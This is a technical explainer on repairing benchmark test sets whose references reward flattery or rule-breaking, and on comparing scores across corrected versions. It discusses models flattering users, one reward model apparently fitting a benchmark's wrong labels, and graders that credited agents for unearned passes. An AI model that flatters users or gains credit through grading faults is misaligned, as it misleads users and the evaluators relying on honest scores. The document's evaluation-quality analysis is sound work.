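A list of mislabelled items can also reveal a model that has learned the test set's wrong labels. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) looked for mislabelled items by fitting a statistical model of ability to many models' answers. One leading reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land considers this consistent with leakage or excessive tuning to the benchmark. That reward model would have been a particularly bad choice for checking the labels, since it would have missed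 most of the errors.

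## What are the ways to repair the test set, and what does each cost?

Once the team has confirmed its list of 80 flattering references, it can repair the test in five ways. The table shows each one applied to the job application item, where the preferred reply praises the misspelt letter and the rejected one points out the mistakes.

| Repair | What the team does with that item | Items in the main score |
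|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removes it | 920 |
| Rewrite | Writes a new preferred reply | 1,000 |
| Swap | Makes the honest reply the preferred one | 1,000 |
| Report separately | Keeps it, but scores it apart from the clean subset | 920 |
| Change the metric | Keeps the stored reply, but also checks outputs against the letter itself | 1,000 |

The right choice depends mostly on whether the item already contains an acceptable reply, and on how far the team trusts its list.

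### Deleting the item

Deleting items requires no new writing and can't create a new bad reference, but it makes the score less precise. The standard error of an accuracy score, which measures how much the score would vary with a different sample of items, is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ items. Cutting a test set from 1,000 items to 920 raises the standard error by only about 4%.

Heavier filtering costs much more. When Kumar and colleagues filtered PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, they kept only pairs with a safe preferred reply and an unsafe rejected one. That left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs, or 11.8%. For a test set cut this far, the standard error grows by a factor of

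$$\sqrt{\frac{92{,}840}{10{,}931}} \approx 2.9 .$$

They filtered the whole collection first and then set aside 2,185 of the remaining pairs as a test set. At 90% accuracy, a test set of that size has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for one made from the same fraction of the unfiltered collection. The lost precision matters because the five training methods they compared scored within about three points of one another on this test.

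The filter also changed what the test covers. PKU-SafeRLHF's share of the pairs rose from 47% to 64%. The ordinary requests for advice that make up most of HH-RLHF disappeared because both replies to them are safe. The filtered test can't show whether a model prefers the more helpful of two safe replies or recognises the less harmful of two unsafe ones.

Most of this loss is avoidable in a test scored by pairwise accuracy. By the judge's labels, only about 1,000 of the 92,840 pairs have an unsafe preferred reply and a safe rejected one. Deleting only those would keep about 99% of the collection. Kumar and colleagues had good reason to be stricter, because they wanted training data that showed a model safe behaviour. A team repairing a test only needs to delete the items that reward the banned behaviour under that test's scoring method.

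Even strict filtering doesn't guarantee a clean set, because Kumar and colleagues' judge sometimes passed unsafe replies as safe.

Deletion can also remove the prompts that matter most. Suppose users share their own writing in 100 of the 1,000 flattery prompts, and all 80 flattering references are among those 100. Deleting those 80 prompts leaves only 20 in which users share their writing, about 2% of the remaining test, so a model that flatters only people who share their writing would lose very few points.

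### Rewriting the reference

In a test made of conversations, deleting one reply leaves a gap, and deleting every conversation with a bad reply may leave almost nothing. When Dziri and colleagues built FaithDial, they gave this as a reason for editing Wizard of Wikipedia instead of filtering it. Their 5,649 conversations contain about 4.5 wizard replies each, and 28.6% of those replies were free of hallucination. If hallucinations occurred independently across replies, only about 20 conversations would have remained after filtering.

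Workers first classified each wizard reply. If it was hallucinated, they replaced the unsupported content with information from the source text, in their own words because the instructions banned copying. If the text didn't answer the seeker's question, the worker had to say so in the new reply and continue with something the text did contain. Workers also improved empty replies such as "That's nice" and replies that kept to the text but didn't address the seeker's question.

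Ten trained workers edited 84.7% of the wizard's replies, 21,447 in all. Three new workers then judged 500 of the edited replies, and by majority vote 94.4% were faithful to the source. The contamination rate had therefore fallen from about 71% to about 6%. The editing also required a qualification test, several trial rounds and a linguistics student who checked samples of everyone's work each day.

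Dziri and colleagues also measured agreement between annotators, but only on the labels. Fleiss' kappa was 0.75 for whether and how a reply was supported, and 0.61 for the type of remark, such as a question or a personal disclosure. They had no straightforward way to measure agreement on the edits, but argue that workers who label reliably will generally edit well too. That is plausible, but label agreement is only indirect evidence about the edits. Two workers can agree that the wizard's love of surfing is invented and still write very different replacements, and a word-overlap score would depend on which one became the reference.

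Rewriting can also impose the editors' preferences on the test. If they paraphrase the source in the reference, a chatbot that quotes the source word for word will match the reference less well than one that paraphrases, even though quoting is faithful.

In a conversation, editing a reply also changes the prompt for every later reply. Workers had to edit 28.1% of the seeker's messages so that they still made sense. In the surfing conversation, the seeker originally went on to ask where the wizard liked to surf. Because the wizard's edited reply explained that it was a bot, a worker replaced this with a question about waves outside the ocean. Except for replies at the very start of a conversation, outputs from old runs therefore mostly answer prompts that are no longer in FaithDial, so a team can't fairly grade them against the new references.

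Rewriting works best when each prompt has a single reference. It works poorly for the 80 pairs in the flattery test, because their rejected replies are already honest. If the team wrote a new honest reply to the job applicant and stored it as preferred, the item would compare two honest replies and no longer test for flattery.

### Checking a rewrite

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct way to check repairs. In SWE-Bench Pro, a coding agent receives written instructions for a change to real software, and hidden tests grade the result. Most of the defects the team repaired were hidden tests that required something the instructions never mentioned, or faults in the grading setup. None were rule-breaking references, and the team left every reference solution unchanged, but its repair rules would also be useful for a test set with bad references.

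If a hidden test checks some behaviour, the instructions must state that behaviour without revealing how the reference solution produces it. One test, for example, expected an app to appear as "Sample", while an agent that followed the instructions would report "Sample.app". The engineers repaired the task by adding that the suffix should be removed. They were not allowed to edit a test to agree with the instructions, or to rewrite the instructions to match a wrong test. When the fault was in the test itself, they generally discarded the task. (They did add one check to one test.)

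A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the revised instructions alone. The revision went into the benchmark only if this solution passed the hidden tests. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The 23 engineers spent 404 hours ruling on the 200 tasks that the final round of audits had flagged, or about two hours per task.

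Dan and colleagues contrast this with SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark, whose developers checked their changes by having models attempt the tasks. Checking with models is presumably cheaper, but a model that memorized the original solution in training could pass even if the instructions were still unclear.

A team could check a repaired flattery item in the same way. Someone who has never seen the old pair would read the prompt, the behaviour rules and the two replies, with the replies shown in random order. The team would keep the repair only if that person picked the new reference.

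### Swapping the preferred and rejected replies

Swapping is the obvious repair for the job application item because the honest reply is already in the pair. It keeps all 1,000 items and all the prompts, and takes almost no extra work once someone has read the pair. It also makes each of the 80 items a working test of flattery. In the earlier example, model A, the more honest one, leads model B by two points after deletion and by about six after swapping.

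However, swapping only works if the rejected reply is acceptable. According to the labels from Kumar and colleagues' judge, swapping could repair only about 0.4% of the unsafe references in PKU-SafeRLHF and about 27% of those in HH-RLHF. In the remaining cases, it would replace one unsafe reference with another, usually a worse one.

Errors in the list of flagged items also do more harm with swapping than with deletion. Deleting all 92 items that the judge flagged in the earlier example leaves 1.8% of the references bad. Swapping all 92 repairs 64 references but spoils the 28 sound ones. Together with the 16 bad references that the judge missed, that makes 44 wrong references among 1,000, or 4.4%. Each of the 28 new references would be a reply that annotators had rightly rejected, though not all of them would be flattering.

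In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared removal and flipping (their word for swapping) on training data. They used several methods to find suspect pairs in four preference datasets, trained a model on each cleaned version, and scored the trained model's replies with a separate reward model. Five of the methods had both a removal and a flipping version, and removal gave the higher average score in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

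The largest difference between removing and flipping suspect pairs was on PKU-SafeRLHF. When suspect pairs were identified by a majority vote of six reward models, the average score was 6.32 for the uncleaned data, 8.48 after removal and 3.18 after flipping. Yeh and Li point out that flipping doesn't help when both replies are harmful. On another dataset, HelpSteer2, they read 50 of the suspect pairs and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Some suspect labels were also correct, so flipping made them wrong.

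These results come from training, where losing some examples often does little harm. Deleting examples does more harm in a small test set, and a team that has read all 80 pairs avoids the main risk of flipping, so the results are mainly a reason to avoid automatic swaps.

### When a model decides which labels to swap

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) flipped labels automatically on a large scale in *RLTHF*. They were testing a cheaper way to label preference data, in which a language model labels everything and people correct only the cases it probably got wrong. To measure its accuracy, they needed trustworthy human labels, but the public datasets contained many mistakes. So they trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They used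 the resulting labels as ground truth in all their experiments.

This repair is circular because, after the flips, every label checked with the reward model matches that model's output, so its accuracy on those labels is 100% by construction. Any model with similar preferences will also score well. If the reward model was wrong about a pair and the human label was right, the new answer key contains the reward model's mistake, and a better model loses a point for judging that pair correctly.

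The labelling method that Xu and colleagues were testing also relies on reward models, which makes its results hard to interpret. With people labelling only 6% of HH-RLHF, it reached 89.6% accuracy. That is very high for a dataset on which Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, probably partly because the flips had removed the labels that reward models are worst at predicting.

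Xu and colleagues offer some independent evidence for the flips. They trained one model on the original labels and another on the flipped ones, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each model's replies with those of a common baseline. On HH-RLHF, the model trained on flipped labels won 55.7% of its comparisons, and the model trained on the original labels won 51.0%. On TL;DR the figures were 60.2% and 59.4%, a difference that could be chance with 4,000 test prompts. They conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. That seems reasonable for HH-RLHF, but the flipped labels could be more accurate on average and still be wrong about a particular behaviour.

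In the flattery test, this procedure could make the problem worse. Suppose the annotators preferred flattery in 80 of the 100 prompts where users shared their writing, and honesty in the other 20. A reward model trained on similar labels might score flattery higher on all 100. The procedure would then keep the 80 bad labels and flip the 20 good ones, raising the contamination rate from 8% to 10%. To avoid this, the decision to swap has to come from a source other than the suspect labels, such as a person applying the written rule.

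### Keeping the item but reporting it separately

A team can also leave the test set unchanged, mark the 80 items and publish two results. Model A would score 90% on the clean subset and favor flattery on 5% of the marked items. Model B's figures would be 88% and 60%. A higher second figure is worse, as with the impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating.

This preserves all the information, and the old model's result on the marked items, if the team still has it, is the missing $w$.

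The second result is less precise because it is based on only 80 items. B's 60% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so this test can separate A from B but not two models that are five points apart. The bad references also stay in the published file, so anyone who runs the usual scoring script on the whole file will get the old, misleading number.

*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* describes a related approach. Its main dataset is WikiBio, in which each table holds facts about a person. Three workers judged whether each reference contained only information from its table, and the majority said yes for 38% of the references. Agreement was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.30), because the workers sometimes differed on what one could reasonably infer from a table.

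The researchers kept the other 62%. They built sets of items with different shares of supported references and measured, for each set, how well automatic metrics agreed with human judgements of the systems. BLEU's agreement varied widely. When the researchers compared 13 versions of the same system, BLEU did worst on the items whose references were all supported. Those references tended to leave out much of what was in the table, so BLEU penalised systems for including other correct facts. Deleting the unsupported references would therefore have made BLEU a worse guide for choosing between similar systems.

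### Changing the metric

The same paper's metric, which also checks the output against the table, is called PARENT. The example of a musician, Michael Dahlquist, shows why the table matters. The reference describes him as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, but the table doesn't mention the band. The scores for three possible outputs, all of which also give his dates correctly, are:

| Output describes him as | BLEU | PARENT |
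|---|---|---|
| A drummer in the California band Grateful Dead (false) | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| A drummer | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| A drummer from Seattle, Washington (in the table) | 0.73 | 0.84 |

BLEU puts the false description first, because it has the same shape as the reference.

PARENT starts by giving every phrase $g$ of one to four words a weight $w(g)$ between 0 and 1, which estimates how well the table supports it. In the simplest version, the weight is the share of the phrase's words that occur in the table. "Silkworm" gets 0 and "Washington" gets 1.

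The precision part, $P$, measures how much of the output is correct. A phrase earns full credit if it occurs in the reference, and otherwise earns $w(g)$. Leaving aside repeated phrases, and writing $m(g) = 1$ if the reference contains $g$ and 0 if it doesn't,

$$P = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\Big[m(g) + \big(1-m(g)\big)\,w(g)\Big],$$

where $G$ is the set of phrases in the output. The recall part measures how much the output covers. Against the reference, each phrase counts in proportion to its weight:

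$$R_{\text{ref}} = \frac{\sum_{g \in \text{ref}} w(g)\,\mathbb{1}[g \in G]}{\sum_{g \in \text{ref}} w(g)} .$$

An output therefore loses nothing here for leaving out "Silkworm". A second recall score, $R_{\text{table}}$, measures how much of the table the output mentions. PARENT combines the two as $R = R_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\,R_{\text{table}}^{\,\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the table, and then combines $P$ and $R$ into a single score. (The full version calculates $P$ and $R_{\text{ref}}$ separately for each phrase length and averages the results.)

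To test PARENT, the researchers collected 8,800 human comparisons covering 16 systems and the references. PARENT's average correlation with human judgements was 0.84, compared with 0.48 for BLEU and −0.03 for one version of ROUGE, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Without the weights $w(g)$, PARENT's correlation fell to 0.17, so the check against the table is essential. People also rated the best family of systems above the references, which is another reason not to treat the references as ideal answers.

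PARENT is much less reliable for single outputs. Given two descriptions of the same person, it scored the one people preferred higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for guessing. On another dataset, whose references people had written specifically for the task, the better of PARENT's two versions had a correlation of 0.85 and BLEU had 0.82. PARENT therefore helps most when the references are bad.

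Changing the metric does not alter the test items, and a team that kept its old outputs can rescore them. But the new metric must check outputs against something other than the reference. The flattery test has no table, only the user's letter and the behaviour rules, so a person or a model judge would have to check the outputs.

PARENT's precision formula would also need to change. It gives full credit to any phrase in the reference, even if the table doesn't support it. The researchers argue that a system is very unlikely to produce the same unsupported phrase by chance. That is reasonable for "Silkworm" but much less so for "a wonderful letter", which is just what a flattering model would write. A version for flattery would have to give no credit for phrases that break the rules, even when they are in the reference.

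## How far do scores and rankings move when a test set is corrected?

Suppose the developer deletes the 80 bad items from the flattery test and scores this year's model, B, at 88.0% on the remaining 920. Last year's model, A, scored 83.2% on all 1,000. B's score is 4.8 points higher, but some or all of that difference may come from removing the bad items.

### Separating the model from the test

Write $S_{\text{old}}$ for a score on the original test and $S_{\text{new}}$ for a score on the corrected one. Subtracting and adding A's score on the corrected test gives

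$$S_{\text{new}}(B) - S_{\text{old}}(A) = \underbrace{S_{\text{new}}(B) - S_{\text{new}}(A)}_{\text{change of model}} + \underbrace{S_{\text{new}}(A) - S_{\text{old}}(A)}_{\text{change of test}} .$$

The developer knows only the total change, 4.8 points, which could be any combination of the effect of changing the test and the effect of changing the model. The developer can separate the two only by scoring one of the models on both versions of the test. A gets 90.0% on the clean items, so changing the test added 6.8 points and changing the model from A to B subtracted 2.0, which means B is the worse model.

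The developer could instead run B on the original test, where it scores 85.8%. The change of model then accounts for +2.6 points and the change of test for +2.2. The total is still +4.8, but B looks better than A. Both calculations are correct, but the +2.6 comes from a test that rewards flattery and the −2.0 from one that doesn't. Running the old model on the new test is therefore more useful than running the new model on the old test.

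### Why models shift by different amounts

A model's score on the original test is $(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon v$, where $a$ is its accuracy on the clean subset and $v$ is the share of the bad items on which it sides with the flattering reply. After deletion, its score is just $a$. The shift is

$$a - \big[(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon v\big] = \varepsilon\,(a - v).$$

A gains 0.08 × (0.90 − 0.05) = 6.8 points, and B gains 0.08 × (0.88 − 0.60) = 2.2 points. A, the better-behaved model, gains more because it scored almost nothing on the deleted items. A model that chose the flattering answer on the bad items more often than it chose the right answer on the clean ones would lose points.

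| Version of the test | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 85.8% | −2.6 |
| 80 items deleted | 90.0% | 88.0% | +2.0 |
| 80 items swapped | 90.4% | 84.2% | +6.2 |

If the developer swaps the labels instead, the score shifts by $\varepsilon(1-2v)$. A then gains 7.2 points and B loses 1.6, so the size of the shift, and sometimes its direction, depends on both the model and the repair.

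Old scores can't be converted into new ones by adding a constant, because B would stay ahead. No other conversion based only on the overall score would work either, because models with the same old score can have different new ones. For example, a third model with $v$ = 0.60 and $a$ = 0.852 would have scored 83.2% on the original test, the same as A, but after deletion it would score 85.2% and A would score 90.0%.

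Random wrong labels are much easier to deal with. With such labels, $v = 1-a$, so the shift is $\varepsilon(2a-1)$. If 8% of labels were random errors, A would gain 6.4 points and B 6.1. Adding about six points to every old score would therefore be a reasonable conversion for models of similar ability.

Deletion can also make a test easier or harder. In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) filtered three reasoning benchmarks, keeping only questions that one model could answer correctly with several different amounts of help. They didn't correct any answers, but the filtering still changed the tested models' accuracy, by under 2.4% on two benchmarks and by 9.81% on Math-Hard, where it had removed about 40% of the questions. They suspect the remaining Math-Hard questions are easier. Deleting 8% of a test should usually matter less, but part of the resulting shift in scores may still reflect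 a change in difficulty.

Nearly all the published before-and-after measurements concern ordinary faults, such as wrong answers, unanswerable questions and broken graders. They can show whether real corrections change some models' scores more than others and whether the ranking changes. But they are a poor guide to how far rule-breaking references would move a score, because most ordinary errors lower good models' scores without raising the scores of models with any particular flaw.

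### GPT-4 on both versions of WorkBench

WorkBench gives an AI agent 690 office tasks, such as moving meetings and sending emails, and compares the resulting calendar, inbox and other records with a stored correct version. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) corrected the benchmark and ran GPT-4 on both versions in the same way. GPT-4 completed 49% of tasks on the old version and 57% on the new one. Because the model was the same, they attribute the eight-point increase to the corrections.

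This makes it possible to split up two years of apparent progress. The best agent in 2024 was GPT-4, with a published score of 43%, and the best in June 2026 was Claude Fable 5, with 97.7%. Six of the roughly 55 points between them are the difference between GPT-4's published score and its new score on the old version, presumably because Styles and Miller ran the model differently. The corrections account for another eight, which leaves about 41 points between the two models on the corrected benchmark. Even that gap may overstate the progress, because the tasks and answers have been public since 2024 and newer models may have trained on them.

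GPT-4's eight-point change can't be used to adjust other models' scores. The corrections changed the wording or stored answer of 56 tasks (8%), and they affected about 14% of tasks when changes to what the grader accepts are included. A strong model that had failed those tasks only because they were faulty could gain most of the 14 points, while a weak model that would have failed them anyway would gain almost nothing.

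Only one of the corrections that Styles and Miller describe concerns a rule-breaking reference answer. The task is to push a meeting back by two hours, which would make it end at 6:30 pm, but the prompt also forbids meetings that end after 6 pm. The reference answer had the meeting moved, so an agent that correctly refused was marked as failing. Correcting one task in 690 can move a score by at most 0.14 percentage points. Most of the other corrections fix ordinary errors, such as a date range that was off by a day and prompts with "more than" where the reference answer was based on "less than".

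### Replaying 4,320 conversations

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found a much larger shift in his own results on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that preceded τ²-bench. The references were sound, and the fault was in how his evaluation software used the benchmark's grader.

To grade a conversation, the grader resets the database, carries out the reference actions to determine the correct final records, and leaves the database in that state. This fault doesn't affect the official τ-bench software, which uses the grader's first verdict and doesn't check the database again. Chen's software graded each conversation separately after it had ended, when the database already contained the reference solution, so an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye could pass the database check.

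Chen couldn't regenerate the 4,320 stored conversations because the provider offered no way to reproduce a model's output exactly. Instead, he replayed every recorded action on a clean database and compared the result with the correct final state, which required no new model calls. The replay reproduced all 33,402 recorded responses from the benchmark's tools character for character, as well as the original results of 137 conversations that the fault could not have affected.

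Overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The replay turned 1,244 passes into failures and no failures into passes.

| Agent | Original success rate | After replay | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98% | 64% | −34 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 98% | 73% | −25 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96% | 72% | −24 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 86% | 53% | −33 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from first place to third. Its original lead was only 0.3 points, which could easily have been chance, and the 1.2 points between the two leading Qwen models after the replay could be chance too. The better-supported change is that both of these models are now clearly ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by 8.8 and 7.6 points. (The margins of error are about seven points, and the comparison covers only 30 retail tasks.)

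Like rule-breaking references, this fault gave agents points they hadn't earned. The two agents with the lowest corrected scores had gained the most from it, much as B gained more than A from the flattering references. But this fault rewarded almost any failure, so the size of the drop isn't evidence about references that reward only one kind of failure.

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes a fault that worked in the opposite direction. On the airline tasks of HAL, a public leaderboard, a general-purpose agent program scored 13 points lower than one written for the benchmark, averaged over nine models. The grader ran only if a conversation ended in certain ways. It graded 98% of the specialised program's conversations but only 51% of the general one's, and the leaderboard counted the rest as failures. When Liu graded the remaining conversations from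 the stored records, the general program's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared.

Much of that gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, the general program rose only from 28% to 33%. The same grading rule now applies to both programs, but the 13-point rise probably overstates how many customers' problems the general program had solved without getting credit.

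### Errors that belonged to the benchmark

When models score above 90%, correcting a test set can have little effect on the overall score but still change the explanation for most of the remaining errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took samples from 15 popular benchmarks and gave each question to several models. They checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong, removed the badly written ones and corrected any wrong labelled answers. They call the corrected versions "platinum" benchmarks.

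The researchers could compare errors before and after correction on 14 of the benchmarks. On eight of them, faults in the benchmark had caused most of the models' apparent errors. Such faults accounted for 77% of apparent errors on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and 48% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 5% on a set of high-school mathematics questions. On SVAMP, the researchers removed 27 of the 300 questions and corrected three answers. The average model then made about four errors instead of 19, and its accuracy rose from roughly 94% to 98%.

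Vendrow and colleagues checked only questions that at least one model had failed, so they were likely to find errors that had lowered models' scores. They did not check questions where every model matched a wrong reference answer, and they acknowledge that their error counts are therefore minimums. Any audit that starts from the items models fail could miss errors that raise scores in this way.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OptiMind*, found many more errors in optimisation benchmarks. In these benchmarks, a model turns a business problem into a mathematical program and earns the point if the program's best value matches the stored answer. Experts found that 50% of the items in IndustryOR, 51% in Mamo-Complex and 41% in OptMATH needed correction or clarification. The stored answer was wrong in only 25%, 20% and 6% of the items, respectively. Most of the faulty OptMATH items lacked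 data needed to solve the problem.

They also tested one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the original and cleaned benchmarks with the same method. Its accuracy rose from between 40% and 60% to between 70% and 90%. This rise of around 30 points comes entirely from the change of test. Anyone who compared a new model's score on the cleaned benchmarks with an old published score could easily mistake the effect of the cleaning for progress.

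These figures depend on the corrections being right. When Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their corrected questions with another team's version, the two versions disagreed on one, where the other team had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A correction that Zhang and colleagues give as an example also seems to be wrong. In the problem, a company makes two products, with profits of £30 and £10 a unit. The original answer, £146.67, requires making fractions of a unit, and Zhang and colleagues correct it to £160. But requiring whole units can't raise the maximum profit, and the problem's limits allow £160 only if the company makes 2⅔ units of the first product.

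### Changes in rank

Rankings can change a great deal even when all the errors are ordinary ones. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) compares the results of 16 systems that turn questions into database queries on an original and a corrected sample of BIRD, a popular benchmark. Relative changes in accuracy ranged from −7% to +31%, and ranks changed by five places on average and by up to nine. Shuffling 16 entries at random would move them about 5.3 places on average, so the original order was a very poor guide to the corrected one.

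Rankings were much more stable in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which examines image-recognition benchmarks. On a sample of 598 images from ImageNet-Hard, crediting the class that two model judges agreed on raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points. But Kendall's τ between the original and corrected rankings was 0.90, which means that only about 5% of the pairs of models changed places. The corrections probably moved most models' scores by similar amounts, as correcting random errors would.

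A small change in the overall score can hide many changes in individual results, so a team that looks only at the score might conclude that the bad labels didn't matter. In the same work, one model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3% on a set of images after their labels were corrected. The model gained credit on 26% of its original errors and lost credit on 13% of its original successes, where it had named things that were not in the picture. About nine images in 100 therefore changed from wrong to right, and about eight changed from right to wrong.

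Small score changes are often enough to reorder close competitors. *UTBoost* (2025) added stricter tests to SWE-bench and fixed the program that reads the test results. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading agent fell from 55% to 53.6% and the runner-up from 54.2% to 53.6%, tying them for first. The corrections changed 11 of 45 rankings on Verified and 18 of 44 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version.

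Liu also found that an announced correction to the grading of τ²-bench's banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. But a large shift can also come from a fault in the rescoring. When Liu used the benchmark's newer software to regrade four sets of telecom conversations, their scores fell by 59 to 82 points because the software had misidentified the type of agent and rebuilt the test without the customer's tools. The software printed warnings about individual actions but still produced a score.

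The closest measurement to the effect of correcting rule-breaking references comes from τ²-bench's airline tasks. The maintainers substantially changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks but left the airline's policy and database unchanged. Liu regraded 800 stored conversations from four older sets of results, and 77 of them changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

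Some of the 14 changes may have repaired the rule-breaking references that Cao found in these tasks, but Liu doesn't separate those repairs from the rest. Someone could measure their effect by regrading the same 800 conversations with only the rule-breaking references changed.

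## How can results from before and after a correction be compared?

A team's options for comparing old and new results depend mostly on what it kept from the old run. Liu could regrade the τ²-bench conversations because somebody had kept them. Suppose the flattery team has deleted the 80 bad items and wants a corrected score for last year's model, A, which scored 83.2% on the original test.

| What the team still has | What it can do | What it learns about A's score on the 920 clean items |
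|---|---|---|
| A's result on every item | Recount | Exactly 90.0% |
| A's stored outputs | Grade them again | 90.0%, if the grader is reliable |
| Only the model | Run it on the corrected test | About 90%, with some variation between runs |
| Only the total score | Work out the possible range | Between 81.7% and 90.4% |

### Item-by-item results

If the team has a file with A's result on each item, it removes the 80 rows outside the clean subset and counts again. A got 828 of the 920 clean items right and 4 of the other 80, so its score on the clean subset is 90.0%. The new model, B, got about 810 of the same 920 right, or 88.0%. The team can compare the two scores directly because they come from the same items and the same answer key.

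The team can also use the same file if it swapped the labels instead, in which case A scores 904 out of 1,000. The file doesn't work for items whose replies the team rewrote, because A was never tested on the new versions, so the team has to leave those items out for both models. If the team has corrected the test several times, it should compare the models only on items that stayed the same throughout.

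For these comparisons, each item needs an identifier that doesn't change between versions. If a file lists results only by position in the test, they can't be reliably matched to their items after someone deletes a row and renumbers the rest.

### Stored outputs

If the references or the grader changed, the old scores are out of date, but the team can rescore the old outputs. It can grade A's replies from last year against any new references, as long as the prompts haven't changed. Chen's replay of the τ-bench conversations worked this way. If a model judge does the grading, the same version should grade both A's outputs and B's.

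In a pairwise test, the stored outputs are the ratings A gave to the two replies in each pair. These ratings are enough if the team only deletes or swaps items, but if it rewrites a reply, it needs a new rating from A.

Sometimes a summary of the outputs is enough. HealthBench is an OpenAI test of how well models answer medical questions, and long answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to meet the grading criteria. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety testing, the company adjusts for this by deducting 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding points for shorter answers at the same rate. GPT-5.1 had an unadjusted score of 64.2 and an average answer of 4,222 characters, so its adjusted score is

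$$64.2 - 2.99 \times \frac{4{,}222 - 2{,}000}{500} = 50.9 .$$

GPT-5 scored 63.1 before the adjustment, with an average length of 2,904 characters, and 57.7 after it. GPT-5.1 was 1.1 points ahead of GPT-5 before the adjustment and 6.8 points behind after it.

Anyone can make this conversion, because the adjustment is linear and OpenAI published the average lengths. For the flattery test, the equivalent figure is $w$, the number of bad items on which a model favored flattery. If a team publishes $w$ next to the total score, readers can calculate the corrected score even if the item-by-item results stay private.

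### Running the old model again

If the team kept only the model, it can run A on the corrected test. It should also run A on the original test, which makes this a bridge run and shows whether today's setup reproduces the old score. A rerun can differ from the published score by several points, as GPT-4's did on WorkBench.

OpenAI's system cards from 2026 rely on this kind of comparison. The main safety table in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists the new model beside GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant. The older models' scores come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. In the July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores outside the table with those in it, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) repeats the warning.

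This practice gives a fair comparison between the models in one table. It is less useful for tracking change over time, since the latest version of GPT-5.3 Instant may behave differently from the one people used at launch. A developer deciding whether to replace the current model needs the latest version, but measuring whether OpenAI's models flatter less than they did a year ago requires the old one.

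Changing the measure can also make an old prediction impossible to check. OpenAI had forecast how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content in real use. By July, it had changed its forecasting method so much that it could no longer fairly compare the forecast with what happened. It could still compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol by applying the new method to both.

OpenAI also leaves older models out of later tables. It gave HealthBench scores for GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant in May, but not in August. GPT-5.1 Instant's 49.6 from May is comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's 55.0 from August if the test has stayed the same. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant score 49.6 and 51.4 in both tables, but copied scores can't show that the test is unchanged, and OpenAI probably copied these from one table to the next, because the average answer lengths also match to the character.

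### McNemar's test

In the May card, OpenAI uses an "exact paired McNemar test" to mark significant differences between GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant. The test uses only the items on which one model succeeded and the other failed. If the models are equally good, each of these items is equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. The test is "exact" because it calculates this probability directly instead of approximating it.

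A leads B by 18 items on the clean subset. If A alone was right on 30 items and B alone on 12, the p-value is about 0.008, which is strong evidence that A is better. If A alone was right on 58 and B alone on 40, the lead is still 18, but the p-value is about 0.09, because a lead of that size could more easily be chance when the models disagree on more items.

This probably explains an odd pattern in OpenAI's table. GPT-5.5 Instant's score for avoiding disallowed sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806, and OpenAI marked the drop as significant. Its score for hate fell further, from 0.904 to 0.827, but OpenAI did not mark that drop. The hate category may have fewer items, or each of the two models may have passed more items there that the other failed.

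McNemar's test can't detect a bad answer key. In the first case above, suppose B was also right on the four bad items that A got right.

| Items in the comparison | Only A right | Only B right | p-value | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 920 clean items | 30 | 12 | 0.008 | A |
| All 1,000 items, original labels | 30 | 56 | 0.007 | B |

The significance test gives a statistically significant result both before and after the correction, but the two results contradict each other. A team should therefore correct the labels or remove the bad items before testing for significance.

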